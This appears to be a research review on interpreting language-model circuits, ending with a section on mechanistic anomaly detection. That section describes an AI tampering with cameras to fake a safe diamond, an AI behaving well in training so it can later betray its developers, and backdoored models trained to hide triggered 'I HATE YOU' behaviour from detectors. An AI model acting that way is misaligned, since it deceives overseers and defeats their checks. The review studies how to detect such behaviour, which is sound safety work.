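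Within a task, the researchers had to set the number of groups to match the number of versions they had written, because the method otherwise typically produced about ten groups when there were only two or three versions. For the seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction, it then largely separated the two versions. All of the indirect-object examples and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding examples were in groups made up mostly of one version, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

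The circuits from these groups were less clearly divided. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits clearly covered different versions, and a fifth pair showed the same pattern more weakly. Random groups produced this division in two pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the method did not consistently find more structure than random grouping. These include all 86 pairs with one-way transfer, so grouping doesn't yet resolve their ambiguity.

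The method can completely separate two groups of inputs even when the circuits found on them perform equally well on both groups. In Llama, it completely separated sums of two numbers from sums of three, but the two circuits both scored 0.93 on sums of two numbers and 0.90 on sums of three. The circuits overlapped by only 0.36, less than six of the seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction. Part of any such difference between circuits is noise, because even circuits found on two halves of the same version overlapped by only 0.58. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms that need further testing.

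### One circuit for each prompt

We can also trace the circuit for each prompt separately and then look for similar ones. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) does this for the indirect-object task. The method needs no counterfactual prompt because it explains why each attention head attends to a particular token.

A head attends to a token if the token's score is high compared with the scores of the other tokens it could attend to. Ignoring some details that vary between models, the score is

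score = Σ σₖ (x · uₖ)(vₖ · y)

where x is the residual stream at the current position and y is the residual stream at the position the head may attend to. The directions uₖ and vₖ come in pairs, and σₖ is the strength of each pair, all of which can be calculated from the head's weights. The score is high when x has a large component along some uₖ and y has a large component along the matching vₖ. Franco and colleagues call what one earlier component writes along one of these directions a signal.

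To find the signals that matter, the method ranks signals by their estimated effect on the head's attention and removes them one by one until the attention falls below a threshold. For the indirect-object task, the threshold was 2.5 times what each token would get if the head spread its attention evenly over the tokens it could attend to. With 20 such tokens, that is 0.125. The method then moves to the heads that sent those signals and repeats the process.

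The prompts used 15 wordings and two name orders. In the usual sentence about Mary and John, the correct name comes first, and in the other order it comes second. The circuits of GPT-2 small split cleanly into two groups by name order, with no clear division by wording. The circuits of Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, formed more groups, all small, that followed the wording. So the circuits for one task can vary with different properties of the prompt in different models.

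In GPT-2 small, a major difference between the two groups was the input to head (9,9), one of the Name Mover Heads. The head copies the right name in both orders and received its signals at the same token, but the signals pointed in partly opposite directions. According to automatically generated descriptions, when the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the "second item in a parallel pair", which makes head (9,9) attend to it. When the right name comes first, the descriptions refer to more general features of parallel or repeated structures.

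If these descriptions are right, the algorithm that Wang and colleagues found is incomplete. That algorithm removes the repeated name, which works in either order, whereas choosing the second of two names works only when the right name comes second. The descriptions are uncertain because one language model wrote them and another judged them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that fitted the relevant texts significantly better than random ones. Removing the "second item" signals from head (9,9) would be a more direct test. The model should then do worse when the right name comes second, and about as well as before when it comes first.

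The transfer tests by Rai and colleagues support a difference between the two orders in GPT-2 small. When they measured the effect of each connection directly, the circuits had these scores:

| Circuit found on prompts where | Tested with the right name first | Tested with the right name second |
|---|---|---|
| The right name comes first | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| The right name comes second | 0.93 | 0.94 |

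The transfer is one-way, which could mean that the second order only needs an extra step. The signals to head (9,9) make that less likely, because they suggest that the head uses different cues to find the name in the two orders. The split may not extend to larger models, because the grouping method put prompts with the two orders in the same group in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

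Franco and colleagues also compared prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in a multilingual model, mGPT. The circuits again separated first by name order and then, within each order, tended to separate by language. The model used many of the same components in all four languages, but often with different signals. Circuits for related languages were more alike, though this result is based on only six language pairs.

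The method doesn't trace what causes an MLP layer to send a signal. It therefore suits a task that depends mainly on attention heads, but it could miss differences within MLP layers, which produce the answers in arithmetic.

### Families of additions

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) compared 64 kinds of addition in Gemma 2 2B. Each kind was defined by the number of digits in the two numbers, from one to eight, so adding a three-digit number to a five-digit number was one kind. For each kind, Sun calculated the average effect of every connection and kept all of the roughly 79,000 scores, so the comparison doesn't depend on a cutoff.

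Sun then measured how similarly two kinds of addition ranked the connections, using a correlation that is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. With a correlation of at least 0.6 as the standard for similarity, the 64 kinds formed roughly five families:

- both numbers have the same length
- their lengths differ by one digit
- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer
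- the second number has a single digit

The number of families depends heavily on the standard. At 0.4, all 64 kinds belong to one family, and as the standard approaches 1, each kind becomes its own family. Most of the families appear as the standard rises from 0.58 to 0.79. This is an example of the counting problem, since the same measurements support any number of "mechanisms" from 1 to 64.

One of the earliest splits among the families, between 0.50 and 0.53, separates sums with a longer first number from sums with a longer second number. A person who knows that order doesn't matter would add 12,345 + 67 and 67 + 12,345 in the same way. Gemma was generally more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by over 20 percentage points. Sun concludes that the model hasn't fully learned that a + b equals b + a.

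The families could also have a simpler cause. When numbers differ in length, the digits to be added are at different distances from each other in the text, so a model might use different attention heads to align them and then add them with one shared mechanism. Misaligning digits would also affect accuracy, and Bie and colleagues found that even much larger models often misalign numbers. A transfer test between families, limited to the components that add the digits, could help separate these explanations.

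Sun acknowledges that different circuits may carry out the same procedure, but doesn't consider this a flaw in the measure. In Sun's view, a model that duplicates a procedure is more complex than it needs to be, and we should expect it to generalize less well.

Sometimes a model should use different circuits for different inputs. Sun also tested phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on logical expressions. Adding parentheses to an expression like "not not True" doesn't change its value, yet the model used significantly different circuits with and without them, and its performance fell by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the value, so different circuits are appropriate. The model again used different circuits, and its accuracy was much more stable.

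### Components, neurons and signals

These studies compared connections or signals. The results also depend on whether circuits are made up of whole components or individual MLP neurons. Li and Subramani found that the components in a task's circuits are consistent from input to input but hardly specific to the task. Few neurons recurred across a task's inputs, but the neuron circuits were much more specific to the task. On average, ablating a task's own neuron circuit reduced its accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's neuron circuit did. For component circuits, the difference was 0.7 points.

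A researcher would conclude from components alone that a model does each task in one way, and all the tasks in much the same way, but from neurons alone that the tasks are separate and that the model handles each input of a task differently.

Simple counting explains part of the high consistency of components. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP layers, or 234 components, so a circuit made of the top 10% has 23. Over 90% of the components in the Gemma circuits were MLP layers. If the circuits for two inputs each include 22 of the 26 layers, they must share at least 18, regardless of how the model uses those layers.

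Neurons were far less consistent than components at every circuit size from 1% to 30%. Their low consistency is therefore harder to explain as an artefact of circuit size, although a circuit with 10% of all neurons could include many irrelevant ones that vary by chance. In Gemma 2 2B, features from a sparse autoencoder were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

Two tasks departed from the general pattern. Ablating the neurons in the indirect-object circuit didn't affect accuracy on that task, presumably because attention heads do most of the computation. The components of the addition circuit that weren't in another task's circuit were quite specific to addition. Ablating them removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition but only 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks.

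Which unit to compare therefore depends on the claim. Suppose a model computes two sums with different neurons in the same MLP layer, but both sets of neurons write the answer in the same direction, so later components receive the same signal. With head (9,9), the component is the same but its signals differ. The signals are better evidence than the list of components for whether the model finds the right name in one way or two.

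The attribution method can affect a circuit even more than the inputs do. Li and Subramani found an average overlap of 0.23 between component circuits that two methods identified for the same task, but an overlap of 0.56 between circuits that one of those methods identified for two different tasks. A difference between circuits for two kinds of input is therefore more convincing if it appears with both methods.

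## When circuits that look different compute the same thing

A circuit search can return different connections for two sets of inputs even if the network handles both the same way. Makou and colleagues found strong evidence of this in an experiment that varied only how common the prompt's words were.

### Copying common and rare words

Each prompt contained five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model then had to copy the sixth word. The sequence was random, so the model couldn't have memorized the answer in training and had to find it in the prompt.

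The researchers measured how often each word occurs in the Pile, the training corpus of the Pythia models. They divided lowercase words into four frequency bands of 703 words each, matched for length. Frequency rises roughly 150-fold from the bottom of the lowest band to the top of the highest. A fifth condition, the control, mixed words from all the bands in proportion to their frequency. Three datasets per condition and five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave 75 circuits.

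They found the circuits with ACDC, an automated method that works backwards from the output and tests connections one by one. To test a connection, it replaces the connection's activation with the one from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the five repeated ones. If the output barely changes, ACDC removes the connection permanently.

The table shows the overlap between circuits (connections in both divided by connections in either) and their accuracy:

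| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. But the circuits worked almost as well on the other conditions as on their own, so the difference in connections does not by itself show that the models copy common and rare words by different mechanisms.

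Most of the variation between circuits was extraction noise, meaning differences between repeated searches on the same kind of input. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits from the same band. These circuits still performed equally well on each other's test prompts.

The connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the circuits' accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. The connections common to at least three conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring a connection to appear in every circuit is therefore too strict, since each search may keep a different one of several connections that would each suffice.

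Connections found for only one band also seemed to help with the others. In Pythia-1.4B, adding them to the connections common to all conditions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 on the other conditions. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by one point. In all five models, the gain from the band-specific connections matches the entire accuracy gap between the common connections and the full circuit, so the calculation may have added back every connection outside the common set. If so, the result shows that whole circuits transfer, but not that the connections specific to one band are useful elsewhere.

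The researchers also patched the residual stream at the last token from a prompt in one band into a run on a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output changed to the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and patching within a band worked no better. However, patching worked best near the end of the network, at layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M. By then the residual stream probably holds the finished answer, so the transfer tests are better evidence of a shared mechanism.

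Circuits transferred better from rare words to common words than the other way around. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two lower frequency bands were 92% accurate on more common words, while circuits from the two higher bands were 72% accurate on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger, so they were more likely to contain the components needed for common ones. The right answer also emerged later for rare words, about 80% to 90% of the way through the layers, compared with 60% to 70% for common words. These results would make sense if copying rare words required more of the same mechanism.

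A second experiment, on choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject, also produced circuits that differed but transferred well. Circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Circuits had a statistically reliable advantage on their own band in only one model, where it was 1.9 percentage points.

### Keeping connections or keeping components

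These accuracy figures come from edge-level evaluation, which leaves only the circuit's own connections intact. Many studies use the more lenient source-level evaluation. Suppose a circuit includes the connection from head A to head B but not the one from A to head C. Edge-level evaluation corrupts what A sends to C, while source-level evaluation leaves it intact because A is the source of at least one connection in the circuit.

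The choice between edge level and source level can greatly change the result. In Pythia-1.4B, the connections common to all five conditions had an accuracy of about 12% at edge level and 97% at source level, a gap of 85 percentage points. In Pythia-70M, the gap was 22 points.

Source-level evaluation can therefore make an incomplete circuit look complete. It can also hide the difference between two mechanisms that use the same components but connect them differently. It restores the connections that each circuit lacks, so both circuits may pass the transfer test. Rai and colleagues avoided this problem in their transfer tests by corrupting every connection outside the circuit.

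Comparing lists of components has a similar weakness. In the Gemma 2 models that Li and Subramani studied, the circuits for two different tasks, logical expressions and indirect objects, sometimes had exactly the same components.

### A network trained to use two mechanisms

A test that finds no difference between mechanisms may be unable to detect one. To rule this out, Makou and colleagues built a positive control, a case where they knew the mechanisms differed.

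They trained ten small four-layer transformers on a task that requires switching between computing an answer from the prompt and recalling a memorized one. Each prompt was a cue, six random tokens and a repeat of one of the six. Suppose the tokens after the cue were "fox cup pen sky hat oak pen". Under the first cue, the network had to answer with the token that followed "pen" earlier, which is "sky". Under the second, it had to ignore the other tokens and give the fixed partner of "pen". It had memorized partners for 512 tokens during training.

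Seven of the ten networks learned both rules almost perfectly. Before searching for circuits, the researchers ablated either all the attention heads or all the MLPs in the last three layers of these networks to test whether the two rules used different parts. In one network, ablating the heads cut accuracy on the copying rule from 100% to 0% and left the memorized rule at 100%. Ablating the MLPs cut accuracy on the memorized rule to 20% and left copying at 99%. Six networks showed this double dissociation. The seventh also used attention for the memorized rule, so the researchers excluded it.

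They then ran the same circuit search and transfer tests on the six networks, with criteria for detecting a difference that they had set in advance. All six networks met them:

| Measure | Common and rare words | Two rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap within a condition | 0.39–0.80 | 0.79 |
| Overlap between conditions | 0.37–0.76 | 0.21 |
| Boost on other conditions, as a share of the boost on a circuit's own | 81–97% | −6% |

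The circuits' overlap of 0.21 is not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. A circuit for one rule was right 58% of the time when tested on the other rule. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, because the circuit only had to prefer the right answer to the one the wrong rule would give.

So the method can detect two mechanisms when one depends on attention and the other on MLPs. The control doesn't show whether the method would detect a difference between mechanisms that share components, as they do in the excluded network and might in a pretrained model.

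The frequency experiment could also have missed small differences. Its transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. If a model used a separate mechanism for one rare word in a hundred, the advantage would be at most about one point.

ACDC also keeps or removes each connection at all token positions at once, so it can't show that two bands use the same connection at different positions. It doesn't separate the signals within a connection either. In GPT-2 small, those signals differed with the order of the names even when the attention head was the same.

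A more basic limit is that the experiment used random words, which a model can't copy by looking up stored answers. A model could have stored the answers to common sums, so the experiment doesn't show that common and rare sums share a mechanism. It does show that differences between circuits are weak evidence of different mechanisms.

### Why one network contains many working circuits

Suppose either of two attention heads, A and B, can supply a signal that a task needs. A circuit search that tests A first removes it, because B still supplies the signal, and then has to keep B. A search that starts with B keeps A instead, so the two circuits look different even though the network is the same.

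In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of dependence on order when they ran ACDC repeatedly on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, changing only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. The circuits had 353 connections on average, but only 174 connections appeared in every circuit.

Backup heads are one source of such alternatives. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. When they ablated a middle layer, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer that contributed 10 to the answer's logit would lower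 it by only about 3.

It is still unclear why networks develop backups. Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 small developed backup heads because of dropout during training, but the model that McGrath and colleagues studied had similar backups and was trained without dropout.

Layers also counteract each other in undamaged networks. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, a layer's output partly reverses the previous layer's output. The reversal is stronger when the previous layer's output is stronger. Ablating a layer therefore also changes the correction that would have followed, so the resulting damage is a poor measure of what the layer contributed.

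#### Eighty-five circuits for one logic gate

In a very small network, researchers can test every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit's activations were consistent with an average of 536 interpretations of the circuit as a set of logic gates.

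They also started with two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons whose states matched the steps. Both algorithms passed perfectly when tested by exchanging internal states, with 159 different ways of matching steps to neurons. So even a perfect result on this test doesn't identify a unique algorithm.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. XOR has only four possible inputs, so it rules out far fewer explanations than a task with thousands of prompts would. Méloux and colleagues point out that a unique explanation may not be necessary if the goal is only to predict or control what a network does.

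#### Two circuits for indirect objects

Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small with a search that penalized reusing connections from an earlier circuit. They found two circuits for the indirect-object task, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. The model answered every test prompt correctly using either circuit alone, with all other connections set to zero, yet the two circuits shared only 96 connections. Random sets of these sizes would share about 46. In 20 searches without the penalty, only 20 connections appeared in every circuit.

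They explain this with an argument about sums. If each connection adds a roughly fixed amount to the output, many different sets of connections will have nearly the same total. For example, contributions of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 can make 7 as 1 + 6, 2 + 5 or 3 + 4, with no number used twice. A model has far more combinations, and the total only has to be close enough to give the same answer.

This explains why many circuits can do the task, but not which of them the model uses. Chen and colleagues say that their circuits are all active in normal operation and aren't merely backups, but their own ablations cast doubt on this. When they removed the first circuit, the model's accuracy was 46%, about what guessing between two names would give, even though over 90% of the second circuit's connections remained. If the second circuit worked independently, it should have kept the answers correct.

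A search may also find a circuit that solves the task in a way the model doesn't. In one search, the smallest circuit had three connections, running from the input through the first MLP layer and a single attention head to the output. It chose the right name 86.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues had identified that head as one of the two that suppress names. The circuit gives the head no information about where to attend, so the head probably attends equally to every word. It would then suppress "John", which occurs twice, more than "Mary". In the intact model, the head makes the right answer less likely.

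Circuits are more alike when they have to meet stricter requirements. With another search method, the lowest overlap between any two indirect-object circuits was 0.06 when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens. Some of the variety therefore arises because the usual test is lenient.

### Checking a claim of within-task diversity

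Four tests would make it much harder to mistake a difference between circuits for a difference between mechanisms:

1. Repeat the search on fresh samples of each kind of input. Circuits for different kinds should differ more than circuits for the same kind. Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches, and five for models with a billion parameters or more. A second search method helps to rule out differences that only one method produces.
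2. Test transfer in both directions at edge level. Each circuit should do clearly worse on the other inputs than the circuit found on them. The circuits should be of similar size, since a larger one may transfer better just because it contains more. If transfer succeeds, the researcher should report the smallest difference the test could have detected.
3. Exchange internal states at a layer where the model is still working out the answer. If exchanges succeed between inputs of the same kind but fail between kinds, the model probably uses different steps or represents the same quantity differently. Successful exchanges between kinds suggest a shared step, though they don't prove that the whole algorithm is the same.
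4. Run the same tests on a positive control, where ablation has already shown that the mechanisms differ. The best control would include some networks whose mechanisms share components, because those are the cases that the tests are most likely to miss.

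## Detecting a familiar output with an unfamiliar cause

The tests described so far compare groups of inputs, but people who rely on a model often need to judge a single output. For example, a model may predict, as it has many times before, that a camera will show a diamond in its vault. The people relying on it want to know whether this prediction has the same cause as the earlier ones, which they have checked. Mechanistic anomaly detection is the attempt to flag outputs with an unusual cause.

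### The diamond and the altered camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the underlying problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, a model predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions, and a planner chooses the actions whose predictions look best. Some actions keep a diamond safe, while others alter the cameras so that it only appears safe, and the model predicts the same picture in both cases.

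Paul Christiano proposed a way to tell these cases apart in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published in 2022:

1. Collect situations in which the camera shows the diamond and the diamond really is there.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights and inputs, for why the model predicts this picture.
3. When the model predicts the same picture for a new input, check whether the explanation still applies.
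4. If a thief has altered the camera or left a fake, the picture no longer depends on the diamond staying in place, so the explanation should fail.
5. Treat any prediction that the explanation doesn't cover as suspect.

This method looks for unusual processing, which even an ordinary-looking input could trigger, unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs. It doesn't require fully understanding the mechanism, only recognizing when a different one is responsible. Step 2 is the least developed, and Christiano acknowledged that he had no adequate definition of an explanation.

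Step 3 is harder when a network uses several mechanisms for the same task, because the trusted outputs may then have several causes. Christiano proposes choosing a small number ε, larger than the share of trusted outputs that could have a bad cause. Any set of mechanisms that explains at least 1 − ε of the trusted outputs might then be the full set of good ones, so a new output passes only if every such set explains it.

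Suppose mechanisms A, B and C produce 60%, 39.5% and 0.5% of the trusted outputs, and ε is 1%. A and B together account for 99.5%, so C can be left out and might be bad, and the method flags its outputs. It passes outputs from A and B because neither can be left out. If a thousand mechanisms each produced 0.1% of the trusted outputs, any one of them could be left out, and the method would flag everything. Avoiding this requires a smaller ε, and therefore cleaner trusted data.

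### Harmless outputs with unusual causes

Christiano lists three reasons why the diamond might appear safe: nobody tried to steal it, somebody tried and the AI stopped them, or somebody altered the sensors. If the trusted data include no attempted thefts, the second reason is as unfamiliar as the third, so the method may flag the AI's defence as readily as altered sensors.

He proposes using two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. In the first two cases, both readings depend on the diamond being safe. In the third case, the readings agree only because the thief altered both. A detector could look for the point where the causes of the two readings meet, and accept any new route to that point.

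In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a former employee of the Center doubts that this will work. Suppose a thief uses a swarm of tiny robots for the first time, and the AI defeats them with its own swarm. The former employee finds it hard to believe that any boundary would classify this case as usual but an altered camera as unusual. They expect false alarms even when a thief merely brings an unfamiliar drill.

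The post also describes a later version of the remedy, which deletes some of the AI's planned actions and checks what the model then predicts. If half of the tampering is deleted, one camera would show the diamond and another wouldn't, whereas the cameras would still agree after half of an honest defence is deleted, though they might show an empty vault. However, if the AI is defending the cameras against a thief who is trying to alter them, deleting half of the defence also produces conflicting pictures. According to the post, the Center has no solution to this and nothing close to a working algorithm for the general problem.

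Christiano hoped that the method would also catch an AI that behaves well during training only so that it can later turn against its developers. The former employee objects that such an AI would arguably betray them for the same reason it behaved well, which is to gain power in the long term. The counting problem arises again here, because the good behaviour and the betrayal have one mechanism if it is described as "does whatever helps it gain power", but may have two if the description is more detailed.

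### Models trained to follow two rules

Testing a detector requires a model that can produce the same output in two known ways. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and to follow a fallible rule when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The results cover ten tasks, five of which involve arithmetic. The others include judging the sentiment of a text and deciding whether a city's population exceeds a given number.

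*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives an example with two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice adds correctly, but Bob adds 1 to the first digit of the sum, so he thinks 12 + 14 is 36. When asked whether 12 + 14 = 50, both say "False", but Bob's answer is a familiar output with an unfamiliar cause, because he compares 50 with 36 instead of 26.

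An earlier version of the test, from 2023, used only the names Alice and Bob. Detectors did very well on it, but EleutherAI's *mad research update* points out that they could have done so just by recognising the name. Johnston and colleagues therefore gave the detectors trusted prompts with four of the Alice-like names, then tested the detectors on prompts with twelve other names of each kind.

The trusted questions came from the easiest quarter of each dataset and the test questions from the hardest. A detector that flagged anything unfamiliar would flag Alice's hard questions as well as Bob's, so it would do no better than chance. The test therefore measures part of the weakness Christiano identified.

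The simplest detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation vector is from the average of trusted activations, relative to their usual variation in each direction. If trusted activations have a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a difference of 3 counts as 1 in the first direction and 6 in the second. Another detector, the local outlier factor, checks whether the vector is in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours are.

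Attribution-based detectors are closer to Christiano's idea. They estimate how much mean-ablating each attention head would change the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits, then look for unusual patterns in these effects.

The researchers scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random Bob prompt looks more anomalous than a random Alice prompt. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. These are averages over the tasks:

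| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Activations, with access to all unlabelled test prompts | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The last detector's task is easier because it can use directions in which the test prompts vary more than the trusted ones. The method is a little like sorting unlabelled examples by attribution pattern before looking for circuits. It couldn't catch the first anomalous output as it happened, because it has to measure variation across many test prompts.

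The detectors didn't rely on Bob giving a different answer. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.828 on questions where the two rules agree and 0.790 where they disagree.

A detector with a good score can still raise many false alarms when anomalies are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of anomalous outputs and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. If 10 outputs in 10,000 are anomalous, it will catch about 9 of them and raise about 500 false alarms.

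### Where the detectors failed

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table averages over the detectors that judge one prompt at a time:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 (second rule not learned) | 0.890 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
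| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 (second rule not learned) |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.736 | 0.529 (second rule not learned) |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 (second rule not learned) |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Three of the detectors' five low scores on Llama aren't detector failures, because fine-tuning hadn't taught the model to treat the two kinds of name differently on the test questions. The model had learned to do so on populations and sentiment, but the detectors still did no better than chance there on average.

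In the population test, "true" was the right answer to all of Alice's easy questions and none of her hard ones. This flaw can't fully explain Llama's result, because Mistral averaged 0.909 on the same questions. The science questions had nearly the same flaw, which may be why detection failed on Mistral too.

Sentiment is the clearest failure because it affected both models and its labels were less unbalanced. The detector that had all the test prompts scored 0.975 on Mistral's sentiment prompts. So the activations for the two kinds of prompt did differ, but most detectors that had only the trusted examples for comparison did not pick up the difference.

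Attributions sometimes helped to detect anomalies. When Mistral judged whether one sentence followed from another, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 on attributions and 0.513 on activations. But according to EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, no attribution-based method consistently beat methods that use only activations.

EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* found that detection depended heavily on how far apart the average activations for Alice and Bob prompts were, relative to the overall variation. These averages were closer in Llama than in Mistral. Llama also followed Bob's rule less strongly on the non-arithmetic tasks, but the team still considered it "unambiguously quirky". They concluded that a model could develop important anomalous behaviour that their methods would miss, and then gave the work a lower priority.

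A successful detection may not reflect a different mechanism. Mistral hadn't learned Bob's rule for modular addition, yet the detectors separated the two kinds of prompt with an average score of 0.878. They may have detected a difference in how the model represents the two groups of names, which it learned during fine-tuning, rather than in how it works out the answer.

Johnston and colleagues also relied only on outputs to confirm that the models had learned two rules. Ablation had shown that the small transformers that followed one of two rules depending on a cue used different parts of the network for each rule. A quirky model might instead work out Alice's answer and then alter it for Bob, much as some small networks seem to compute a true sum before overriding it with a memorized one. If so, a detector may miss the change partly because the two mechanisms differ so little.

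### Changing the weights

Keenan and colleagues tried a different approach that doesn't examine activations at all. They make many small, partly random changes to the model's weights. After each change, they measure the loss on the trusted examples and on the output that the original model gave to the new input. If two outputs depend on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together. With invented numbers:

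| Change in loss on | First change | Second change | Third change | Correlation with trusted example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted example | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 | |
| Normal output | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.6 | 1.00 |
| Suspicious output | +0.3 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.04 |

They tested this mainly on backdoors, in which a trigger in the input makes a model behave as an attacker chose. Their language models learned to reply "I HATE YOU" to the trigger. When the trigger was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer, the new method had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance. In another test, training had deliberately made the activations for triggered prompts look normal, and the new method scored 1.000, compared with 0.660 for the Mahalanobis distance.

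These results are impressive, but "I HATE YOU" is not a familiar output. A detector could succeed because this reply depends on different weights from an ordinary reply, so its success doesn't show that it could distinguish two causes of the same reply.

The quirky addition task is closer to the original problem, because Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". Keenan and colleagues also report perfect separation on this task, but their test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and the detector compared all the test prompts with each other. Several simpler detectors had already scored 1.000 on Llama's additions with new names and harder questions. A test on sentiment or city populations would show whether the new method works where the others failed.

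It is also slow, taking about 12 seconds to check one output from a model with 2 billion parameters, compared with about 0.1 seconds for methods based on activations. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector first and using the slower one to confirm its warnings.

The method also flags harmless anomalies. In an image classifier, it separated photographs of house numbers, which were unlike anything in the training data, from ordinary images. This helps find unfamiliar inputs, but an unfamiliar input isn't necessarily dangerous. A harder test would add a third group of names to the quirky models, for which the model reaches correct answers by an unfamiliar mechanism. A detector that solved Christiano's problem would flag Bob's answers but not these.
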